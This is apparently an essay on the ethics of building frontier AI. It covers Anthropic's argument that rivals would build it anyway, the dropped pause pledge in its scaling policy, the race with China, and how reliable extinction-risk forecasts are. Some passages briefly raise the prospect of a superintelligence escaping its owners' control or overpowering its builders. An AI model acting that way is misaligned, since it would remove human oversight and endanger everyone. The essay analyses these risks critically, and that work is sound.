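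In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic argued that people who want to make future systems safe have to work on the most capable ones. It said that some of the worst dangers may appear only in models close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers need to see how each method changes as models grow. If large models do turn out to be very dangerous, experiments on them are probably the only way to get convincing evidence. If nobody can make such systems safe, Anthropic said its role would be to demonstrate this and "sound the alarm" so that the world could stop their development.

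That explains why safety researchers need access to frontier models, but not why they need to build them, since a government could require existing developers to let outsiders study theirs. Anthropic also argued that somebody has to put safety research into real products quickly, which takes an organisation with experience of doing that. It recognised that its work might speed up everyone else's. It trained the first Claude in spring 2022, used it for research instead of releasing it, and began to deploy Claude only once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

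In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei writes of powerful AI that "if one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." He thinks the recipe is so simple that the invention of powerful AI was probably inevitable once people had the transistor.

Amodei (2026) also believes that Anthropic changes how its rivals behave. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he says the company aims to start a "Race to the Top", in which other developers copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. When a candidate joins because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He concludes that Anthropic can make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be without the company.

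### The dropped pledge

In 2023 Anthropic also said it planned to commit publicly not to develop models beyond a certain level of capability unless it could meet safety standards. It made that commitment that September in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

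Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. In the new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says it faces a collective action problem, because the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If one company paused while others pressed on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the paused company would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy now has two lists, one of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the stricter industry list alone.

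When Anthropic (2026) announced the change, it also gave practical reasons: its tests often can't determine whether a model has passed a danger threshold, governments have acted slowly, and a single company may be unable to provide some safeguards, such as security strong enough to keep out the most capable state hackers. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, wrote a personal defence of the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the company had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

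The revision is consistent with the argument about rivals, while the old pledge arguably wasn't. The pledge limited the risk from Anthropic's own models regardless of the effect on total risk, and anyone who cares about total risk wouldn't want a company to keep such a promise if doing so made everybody less safe. But the pledge also gave outsiders a way to check whether Anthropic was more careful than its rivals, and the defence depends on Anthropic being more careful. Anthropic itself says the situation it fears, in which a responsible company pauses and reckless ones race ahead, has not yet arisen.

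### What one company adds to the risk

Suppose the total risk of extinction is 20% if a careful company stays out and 18% if it joins. The company's marginal risk is then minus two percentage points, or 160 million fewer expected deaths among eight billion people. But if its entry makes every developer hurry, the total may rise to 21%, which would mean 80 million more expected deaths than if it had stayed out. These figures, like those in the table, are illustrative.

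The table assumes that two rivals will build superintelligence if the careful company stays out, and that if the company joins them, each of the three is equally likely to build it first.

| What happens | Risk if the careful company is first | Risk if a rival is first | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The careful company stays out | | 20% | 20% |
| It joins, and its rivals carry on as before | 14% | 20% | 18% |
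| It joins, and its rivals copy some of its safeguards | 14% | 17% | 16% |
| It joins, and everyone speeds up | 17% | 23% | 21% |
| It joins but is barely safer than its rivals | 19% | 20% | 19.7% |

Let *q* be the chance that the careful company gets there first, *c* the risk if it does and *r* the risk if a rival does. Let *a* be the amount that its presence adds to both risks by speeding up the race. If its rivals don't copy it, joining lowers the total risk only when

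q × (r − c) > a.

In the second row, *q* × (*r* − *c*) is one-third of six points, or two points. Joining therefore lowers the risk if speeding up the race adds less than two points. If rivals copy the company's safeguards, the company can speed up the race somewhat more and still lower the overall risk.

A company can't easily improve one side of this inequality without affecting the other. Taking the lead raises *q* and gives the company more influence on its rivals, but it also gives them a reason to hurry. Amodei concedes that the Race to the Top works better for the leading company but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record vindicates its strategy overall, and he says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

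Some evidence suggests that rivals copy Anthropic. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first policy, and that some companies have introduced comparable filters to block help with biological weapons. These are real changes, but the frameworks are promises, and nobody has measured how much they lower the risk of extinction. Rivals could copy a weaker commitment as readily as a strong one.

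Anthropic is no longer a cautious follower. Dave Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that it is winning the race, with two consecutive profitable quarters and a share offering on the way. A company in the lead sets the pace, so it is odd for it to explain its speed by pointing to the companies behind it.

The difference between *r* and *c* is the hardest quantity to estimate. Being careful helps only if a developer knows what to be careful about, and Hubinger has said that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. If nobody finds one in time, a careful company's superintelligence might be almost as dangerous as a careless company's. In the last row of the table, where the difference is one point, a third of a point of extra risk from faster development would cancel the benefit of joining.

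Amodei compares the present world with one in which Anthropic never existed, but the company can now choose only what to do next. Much of whatever acceleration it caused has already happened, and if it closed tomorrow, many of its staff and customers would move to rivals. So founding Anthropic could have been a mistake even if closing it now would also be one. Or founding it may have been right while racing for the lead is wrong. The company could stay slightly behind the frontier, as it did in 2022, or release models more slowly. To justify its present course, it has to show that this course is better than those options as well as better than closing.

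The inequality can also hold at any level of risk. If the risk were 50% with a rival in front and 49% with the careful company in front, joining would still lower the total risk by a third of a percentage point. A company could follow this reasoning and keep loosening its safeguards whenever its rivals loosened theirs, as long as it stayed slightly safer than they were.

### One company and the whole industry

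Even if the defence succeeds for one company, the total risk in the example is still 18%. The three developers together can't excuse that risk by saying that a rival would build it anyway, because each developer's rivals are the other two.

Each company's excuse that rivals would build it anyway may still be true, which makes the situation hard to judge. Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, examined this kind of excuse with a story about 100 bandits who raid a village where 100 people each have a bowl of 100 beans for lunch. In the first raid, every bandit takes one villager's lunch. In the second, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl, so no villager would notice what any one bandit had done, but they all still go hungry. Glover argued that each bandit is responsible for a share of the harm, even though no villager can perceive that share.

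If five companies contribute equally to a 10% risk of extinction, this reasoning makes each responsible for two percentage points, or 160 million expected deaths. But a bandit who stays at home leaves 100 beans in the bowls, whereas a company that drops out may not reduce the risk. If it doesn't, a better comparison is Derek Parfit's example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shot made a difference to whether he died, yet it would be absurd to conclude that neither person did anything wrong. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

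By that principle, AI companies can't escape blame just by showing that each is replaceable. The principle is less clearly a problem for a company that *lowers* the risk, because its presence does some good. Such a company differs from Parfit's gunmen in its willingness to stop if the others do. Anthropic's policy includes commitments of roughly this kind. The company aims to follow its stricter recommendations for the industry when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

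#### George the chemist

Bernard Williams (1973), in *A Critique of Utilitarianism*, imagined a man in a similar position. A laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons offers a job to George, a chemist who badly needs work. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone with no scruples, who will pursue the research with more zeal. A utilitarian, who judges acts only by their consequences, would tell George to take the job. Williams thought this answer overlooked the special responsibility each of us has for what we do ourselves. He also thought morality shouldn't require George to set aside his deepest convictions whenever someone else would behave worse.

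Many readers take this seriously and still think George should accept the job if it would really save lives. The case for building AI is weaker, though, because George would do good by working reluctantly and rather slowly in a job that would otherwise go to a zealous researcher. Anthropic is an additional laboratory, and by most accounts an extremely productive one. It doesn't keep OpenAI's researchers out of the field. George would have a much weaker excuse if he built a second weapons laboratory and overtook the first, even if he meant to set a good example.

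#### Whether a careful company wrongs anyone

Suppose a company does lower the total risk from 20% to 18%. In the example, its own system still accounts for about 4.7 of those 18 points (a third of 14%). If that system killed everyone, the company would have killed them, and it could not justify this to the victims by saying that a rival might have done so instead. Some people hold that you may not kill one person to prevent a stranger from killing another. On that view, a company may not create a deadly risk of its own to reduce someone else's.

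But in the usual cases behind that view, one person dies for the sake of another. Extinction threatens the same eight billion people whoever causes it, so a company that lowers the total risk lowers each person's chance of dying and sacrifices nobody. The company is like the gunman who fires only because he can first remove some of the bullets. If another gunman was certain to fire anyway, it is hard to say whom the first has wronged. In a milder catastrophe, one developer's failure might kill different people from another's, so the company could be shifting danger from some people to others, which is harder to justify.

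This argument assumes that the company is right about its effect on the total risk. If it is wrong, it has increased everyone's danger and profited from it, and its sincerity would only partly excuse it. The victims could also complain if the company had sped up the race unnecessarily or had done little to persuade anyone to call it off.

### Can every company be the careful one?

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The two men helped to found OpenAI later that year, and the email became public during Musk's lawsuit against the company. In 2021 a group of former OpenAI employees, including Amodei, founded Anthropic. Worry about how others would handle a dangerous technology helped to create both companies, which are now among the leaders in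 the race to build it.

AI companies can't all be safer than one another, but each might still be safer than a reckless newcomer that would otherwise take its place. Each would have to show that such a newcomer exists. Anyone who founds a laboratory is also likely to overestimate how trustworthy it will be. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a related problem. When several well-meaning people can each take a harmful step independently, whoever most overestimates its value tends to take it. Suppose that one more AI company would make the world less safe, and that each of ten potential founders independently has a 10% chance of believing the opposite. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is about 65%.

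Coxon calls the strategy a "hubristic gamble". The company has to be right that it is more responsible than everyone else, that superintelligence will come soon whatever the company does, and that it can remain responsible under pressure. He doesn't accuse his former colleagues of bad faith. But a company's distrust of everyone else is a poor reason for others to trust it, particularly when several companies make the same argument.

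The software researcher Andy Matuschak, in his notes on *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, found the company's original case unpersuasive. He wrote that it did not discuss incentives, although founders, funders, employees and the organisation itself would all face enormous incentives to accelerate. He also objected that it did not explain why other laboratories would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work. Amodei's account of the Race to the Top partly answers that objection, but the concern about incentives has become more pressing now that the company is about to have public shareholders.

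Amodei would presumably reply that whoever is at the frontier faces these incentives, so it is better if people who worry about them are there. That is fair, but it doesn't help an outsider decide which company will stay worried under that pressure.

### The race with China

A government can impose rules on all its companies, so its version of the defence has to rest on foreign rivals. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that if every company in the democratic world stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he sees no way to convince them to stop. President Trump has said that "Whoever wins AI, wins," and Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) compares a country three years behind in powerful AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

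The argument about China adds a danger that the argument about rival companies doesn't depend on. The worry is that if China built frontier AI first, its system might be less safe, or it might be perfectly obedient and let a dictatorship dominate the world permanently. Someone who fears permanent dictatorship as much as extinction might accept some extra extinction risk to avoid it.

The comparison with Marines holds only if the AI, like Marines, follows orders. A state gains nothing by being first to build a superintelligence that it can't control and that could kill everyone. So the national argument is most convincing for AI strong enough to decide a war but too weak to escape its owners' control. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticised Amodei's essay for concentrating on such modest gains in capability, as if progress would mostly stop there.

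Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman (2024) develop this objection in *The Manhattan Trap*. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that, if so, racing is dangerous for three reasons. A rival about to lose would have a strong motive to attack first, which makes war between great powers more likely. A system able to defeat a superpower might also be able to overpower the people who built it, and a race leaves them less time to learn how to control it. Even if they do control it, the few people in charge would have the means to overthrow their own democracy.

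They also think the two countries are in a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the other does too, and races only because it fears the other won't. They dispute that it is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing no matter what the other does.

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion on grounds of self-interest. They argue that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, would raise the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, and make safety research less likely to succeed. They also doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers, since a country with nuclear weapons can deter an attack even from a more advanced opponent. They think cooperation, perhaps with some carefully designed deterrence, would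 bring most of the benefits of winning at much lower risk.

The obvious reply is that a country can't cooperate alone. *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* in the New Indian Express describes a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which that worry is sometimes justified. Two states choose between racing and pausing, and the result depends on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and how sure they are that the prize exists. Both may pause or both may race. They may also both prefer to pause but distrust each other, or the leader may pause while the laggard races to catch up.

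Amodei's proposals assume that the laggard will sprint, and he wants to keep advanced chips from China so that it can't. In the model, however, the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, not when it has fewer chips. If the model is right, convincing Beijing of the danger would do more to prevent a sprint than export controls would. A two-player game with assumed payoffs can't predict what the Chinese government will do, but it does show what the two sides disagree about.

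The case for haste also depends on how close China is. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that chip controls could give democracies a few years' lead, which they could use to build AI more carefully. The blogger Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks China is already too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the West's dominance. If he is right, the United States can slow down now without losing its lead. A closer race would strengthen the case for haste, but it would also increase the danger that haste creates. Amodei no longer treats China as a reason for full speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he calls building AI too fast "reckless" and asks the industry to improve its models more slowly.

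### Leaving and staying

The argument that someone else would do the work anyway is stronger for most individual employees than for their employers, because a leading company can usually fill a vacancy.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained his decision to join Anthropic in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He wrote that AI had a double-digit probability of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic might play an important part in that. He thought no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive, and he supported efforts to prevent it. He took the job anyway because he believed he could do some good by helping to shape Claude's character and values. His position is consistent, since a person can think an industry should not be allowed to do what it does and still work inside it to make the result less bad, as a doctor might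 treat soldiers in a war she opposes.

Neel Nanda stays at Google DeepMind for a similar reason. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, concluded in May 2024 that he could no longer do that work properly there and resigned. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and he joined Anthropic within weeks.

On this reasoning, the kind of work an employee does matters a great deal. If Hubinger gave up his safety work, the risk might well rise. Someone else can do Coxon's old job in pretraining, but while he did it, his skill went into speeding up the race. The same principle could have led Hubinger to stay and Coxon to leave.

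A resignation can also have effects beyond reducing a lab's staff. Coxon's resignation reached more people in a few days than years of technical papers had, and it prompted Hubinger and Marks to state their own fears in public. People who say their refusal would make no difference overlook such effects. But only the first few resignations are likely to attract so much attention, and if every worried employee left, the people who remained would be those who worried least.

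An employee who stays at a frontier AI company can easily underestimate how much staying biases her judgment. If she has a large salary and shares in the company, she has a strong incentive to conclude that her presence makes the world safer. She may be right, but she would probably believe it even if she were wrong. One test is whether she can name something that would make her leave, and whether she would have given the same answer a year ago.

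### What the defence commits a company to

A company that justifies building dangerous technology by saying others would do it worse has to be open about the danger. Its claim to be better than its rivals depends partly on its honesty, and the public can't call for limits on a risk it doesn't know about. Anthropic is more open than most. It has committed in its new policy to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, including its reasoning on whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. But those reports concern Anthropic's own models, and the defence depends on the company's effect on the total risk. Anthropic should therefore also publish its best estimate of how much it speeds up its rivals and how much safer it expects its own superintelligence to be than theirs.

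Such a company should also support binding limits on everyone, itself included. If it can't stop because its competitors wouldn't, a law that stopped them all would solve that problem. A company that lobbied against such a law would show that competition was never its real reason for continuing. Amodei meets this standard at least in part. In June 2026 he called for rules modelled on aviation, under which outside experts would test powerful models and the government could block unsafe ones. In November he proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent fully self-improving AI. Anthropic's policy also recommends that third parties govern all relevant frontier developers.

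He does not want everyone to stop. In the November essay he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. Only the first is about rivals. If China and every other developer agreed to halt, the other two would still favour going ahead, but he could no longer say that powerful AI was coming regardless. He would have to show that the benefits justify the risk and that going ahead is better than waiting.

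The defence also limits how fast a company may go. A company may need to be near the front to study frontier models and influence rivals, but it doesn't obviously need to be first. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Any speed beyond what safety research and influence require needs another justification, such as revenue.

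Finally, the company needs to say in advance what would make it stop. The old pledge did this, however imperfectly. The policy that replaced it is voluntary and therefore easy to change, and Anthropic amended it three times between February and the end of May 2026. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. That leaves the decision to the company's leaders, who would lose more than almost anyone else by stopping.

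## Whether the estimates are good enough to judge anyone by

Every calculation so far has started from somebody's catastrophe estimate. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should disregard such estimates. The two computer scientists hold that people who forecast extinction from AI have no special knowledge, evidence or models that make their hunches better than anyone else's. They republished the essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, because the estimates were shaping public debate more than ever. In a new preface, they write that the estimates are no more rigorous than before, though they don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone.

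### No past cases, no theory and no track record

An insurer can tell a driver how likely she is to crash because it has records of many similar drivers. Forecasters call such a group a *reference class*. Choosing one always takes judgement, and Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, has defended using loose ones. No country had left the eurozone by 2015, but a forecaster could treat a Greek exit as one more failed negotiation or withdrawal from an international agreement. Extinction from AI is much further from anything that has happened. People have tried animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that none helps anyone judge whether superintelligence is possible or whether people could control it.

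A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has watched an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can estimate from them how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. There is no comparable theory for AI, because the outcome depends on future inventions and on how governments respond. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power a machine would need to match a human brain, but those estimates don't show whether people would lose control of it.

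A forecaster's past successes are little reason to trust an extinction estimate that has neither past cases nor theory behind it, because skill at calling elections is poor evidence of skill at predicting extinction. A track record can also hide large errors about rare events. If one forecaster always gives the true probability and another does the same but never goes below 1%, the second will overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Such events almost never happen, so the error barely affects the second forecaster's score. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, if true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take around 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster was better under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

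Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates tend to be too high. One common scoring rule imposes an infinite penalty on forecasters who call an event impossible if it then happens, so when unsure they do better to guess too high than too low. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in the AI safety community a high p(doom) can signal commitment. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people may also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but set these aside because they think the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom.

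Others also doubt the estimates. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation calls them "prophecies" that depend on untestable assumptions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026). Hinton told the BBC that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". The economist Tim Harford, who quoted Hinton in the Financial Times in September 2026, wonders whether trading p(doom) figures is a way to start serious conversations about AI or to avoid them.

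The figures also change as people repeat them. Hubinger said more than 10% within ten years, but *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (Irish Times, 2026) moved the deadline to 2030, which more than doubles the implied annual risk. Shendruk (2026) made the same change in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, although her point was that the number is only "a hunch with a percent sign". People also interpret the same figure very differently. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would want a number about a thousand times lower before using that term.

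Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, goes beyond saying that nobody knows the risk and argues that it is small. He says that nobody knows how to build superintelligence or whether it is possible, and that enlarging today's language models won't be nearly enough. Vermeer and his colleagues looked at three ways AI might cause extinction (nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate) and concluded that each would need human action and face serious obstacles, though they couldn't rule out extinction. These are proper arguments for a low estimate. But Newport's claim that superintelligence is many inventions away is also a forecast about something unprecedented, and it has no more of a reference class than Hubinger's estimate does.

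### What the forecasting tournaments found

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get better estimates in late 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants, according to Shendruk. Some were experts on AI or other dangers, and others were *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record of predicting things such as geopolitical events. They spent months trying to persuade one another and could earn money by succeeding.

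The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The middle half of the experts' answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. Few participants changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this the best exercise of its kind, and say they would trust the superforecasters if they had to trust either group. But when they read the participants' reasons, they found mostly speculation that anyone might offer.

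The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. The participants looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but much of the disagreement came from differences in outlook that had little to do with AI.

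In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a standing panel about a milder event, in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the panel's answers for two scenarios: slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. The panel's answers without any scenario appear in insider.gr's *Bloomberg: Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article.

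Tetlock is also involved in the new Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO), in which AI models make the forecasts. Harford reports its results as upper limits.

| Forecasters | Outcome | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | extinction | | | 3% | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | extinction | | | 0.38% | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| Experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people | 0.3% | 2% | 5% | insider.gr |
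| Superforecasters, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% | insider.gr |
| Experts, 2026, if progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of people | 1% | 5% | 10% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AIRO's AI models, 2026 | AI kills about a billion people | below 0.5% | below 5% | | Harford |

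Hubinger's estimate is far above all of these. The panel's experts reach 10% only for a milder event, over 74 years, assuming rapid progress. But many people at frontier companies expect rapid progress, so the higher figures are more relevant to them. The estimates also depend on what counts as a catastrophe. The experts in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 above 10% for 18 of 24 AI risks, but they could count $100 billion of damage or the collapse of democratic norms as a catastrophe.

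The superforecasters' estimates have hardly changed. The 2022 tournament put the probability of AI killing at least 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2.1%, The Irish Times reports, and the 2026 panel put it at 2.4%. The forecasters may have expected most of the progress made in those four years, or, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect, there may be little evidence that could change anyone's estimate.

AIRO's forecasts are hard to assess. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI models now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but researchers don't yet know how well that skill carries over to unusual ones. The models have presumably also read the human guesses. AIRO has the advantage of covering smaller disasters, such as the loss of a thousand lives, which people can observe. The 2026 panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would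 kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. If such events come much sooner than forecasters expect, that will be some evidence about larger disasters.

Even the lower figures would worry a regulator. The superforecasters' 2.4% by 2100 is roughly one in 3,000 a year for an event that would kill over 800 million people, while HSE's limit for an accident that kills 50 is one in 5,000 a year. The superforecasters' 2022 figure for extinction, however, is about one in 20,000 a year, which is within HSE's limit for the risk to any one member of the public. Whether AI breaches that limit therefore depends on whose estimate one accepts.

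### Averaging over bad estimates

Suppose nobody can tell whether the risk of extinction over the next ten years is 0.1% or 20%. Any statement about exactly how far it exceeds a threshold is then worthless, but the risk may still be large. Someone who puts 90% of her confidence in the low figure and 10% in the high one should act on an overall risk of

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.09%.

Nearly all of that comes from the view she thinks is probably wrong. HSE's limit for a member of the public allows a risk of about 0.1% over a decade. To bring her average down to that, she would have to be at least 99.5% sure that the 20% view was mistaken, even if the risk were otherwise zero. The sceptics' arguments against forecasting can't justify that much confidence. She would need a very strong argument of the kind Newport makes.

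People dispute how to average the estimates. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates's best estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI was 1.6%. He argued that ordinary averages mislead when the inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude, because a few very high values dominate the result. Commenters on the paper debated whether to use a geometric mean, which gives extreme values less influence. In the example above, it would give about 0.17% instead of 2.09%.

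A geometric mean is the wrong tool for deciding whether to take the gamble, though it may be a sensible way to summarise a crowd's opinions. If a hundred planets took the gamble, ninety at a risk of 0.1% and ten at a risk of 20%, we should expect about two of them to lose everyone, which matches the ordinary average risk of about 2%.

Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this style of reasoning. With billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk seems to justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development, so people can end up making an enormous decision based on an invented number. They compare some versions of this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which the slightest chance of an eternity in hell outweighs everything else. I also invented the 10% confidence in my hypothetical forecaster's high figure, and someone could use the same method to argue for defences against an alien invasion.

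Two per cent is more than the slightest chance, so the comparison with Pascal doesn't fit very well. The aliens are a better objection, because the averaging argument needs some reason to take the high figure seriously. For AI there are several. Unlike the aliens, the system in question is something companies are trying to build. Many specialists also give high figures, and Hubinger says that his own company doesn't yet have a plan for aligning the system.

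*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes a way to discuss the danger without claiming to know its probability. Suppose you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The evidence supports rolling a star to a degree of 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. As many as four sides could have stars, so a star is plausible to a degree of 4/6. The gap of 3/6 represents ignorance about the three unseen sides.

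Two experts can both give a p(doom) of 25% and know very different amounts. One may have solid evidence that splits 25 to 75 for and against catastrophe. The other may have evidence worth only 0.1% for catastrophe and 0.3% against it, with nothing to settle the remaining 99.6%. For the second expert, catastrophe is 99.7% plausible because the evidence counts only 0.3% against it, although almost nothing shows that it will happen. The second expert's position seems closer to what anyone knows about superintelligence. A developer in that position can fairly say that no one has shown its product to be dangerous, but no one has shown it to be safe either.

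Which of these matters more depends on who has to prove what. Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to the liberal principle that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But reasonable people can also reject the belief that superintelligence will be safe, and a company that acts on that belief endangers them. A commenter on the essay argued that if nobody can forecast the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their own claim that restricting AI would increase it. They recommend policies that would help whether the risk is high or negligible, which is sensible but doesn't settle what to do if the risk is high and those policies aren't enough.

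Their argument also applies only to governments. They write that forecasts may be useful to companies and other private decision-makers, so a company can't cite this argument as a reason to ignore its own staff's estimates.

### Judging people by their own beliefs

Whether a person who believes the risk is 10% acts wrongly given that belief is a separate question from whether the evidence makes it wrong to proceed. A man who stirs what he thinks is poison into a guest's tea has done something terrible, even if it turns out to be sugar. If AI is in fact harmless, an engineer who built it for the salary while believing it had a 10% chance of killing everyone is in a similar position, because he was willing to endanger people even though he endangered nobody.

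Narayanan and Kapoor's criticisms therefore don't excuse him. He might say that his 10% was only a loose way to express unease, which is possible and hard to tell from his behaviour. The Irish Times asked why anyone who believed the forecasts would pay into a pension. Someone who sincerely puts the chance of extinction at 10% would still have reason to, because they also expect a 90% chance of needing the money.

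Someone who works on AI despite believing it could be catastrophic isn't necessarily acting wrongly. If he thinks his work lowers the risk, as Nanda does, he may be doing what his beliefs require. The charge of wrongdoing applies to people who think their work raises the risk, or who have never asked whether it does.

A low estimate does not always excuse the person who holds it. In 1877 the mathematician W. K. Clifford imagined a shipowner who doubts that an old ship is safe, talks himself into sincerely believing that it is, and sends it to sea full of emigrants. Clifford thought him guilty of their deaths when it sank, and just as guilty if it had arrived, because he had no right to believe it was safe on the evidence he had. An AI executive who avoids thinking about the risk, or who accepts only reassuring arguments about it, is open to the same criticism.

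Judging people only by their own numbers would also punish candour. Shendruk's list of p(doom) figures gives 10% to 25% for Anthropic's Amodei and ">0%" for OpenAI's Altman. It would be absurd to condemn Anthropic and excuse OpenAI because only one of their chief executives was willing to be specific.

### Are the warnings marketing?

All this assumes that the people who give high estimates mean them. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, told The Irish Times that she suspects the warnings are, for some of them, partly a marketing strategy. Saying that a product could kill everyone implies that it is very powerful. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, finds the timing suspicious, since the chief executives spoke up just as opposition to data centres and to AI in schools was growing. Another theory is that the companies want rules that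 only large, well-connected firms could satisfy.

Forecasts can serve other purposes. Harford retells a story about the astrologer of Louis XI of France, who had correctly predicted a lady's death. The king planned to have the astrologer killed and asked him to predict when he himself would die. The astrologer survived by answering that he would die three days before the king.

The history of the warnings counts against the idea that companies invented them to sell AI. Astral Codex Ten points out that Amodei was debating the dangers of superintelligence with Yudkowsky in October 2013, when he didn't work in technology. Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, before he had an AI business. Most of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey have no company affiliation, and many of them share the fear. Some people have also risked or given up money to warn others. Kokotajlo risked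 losing $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, and Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic.

Warning of catastrophe doesn't seem to work very well as a sales technique. Lennard concedes that AI stocks fell during the September warnings. Huang and LeCun also have AI businesses to promote, yet they dismiss the danger.

That evidence makes outright invention unlikely, at least for the people it covers. But the companies may still benefit from the fear now. A sincere belief can also be convenient, and people tend not to scrutinize convenient beliefs. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* makes the subtler charge that technology companies promoted a myth of their own genius so successfully that they came to believe it. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* observes that few people consider that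 the warnings might be sincere but wrong.

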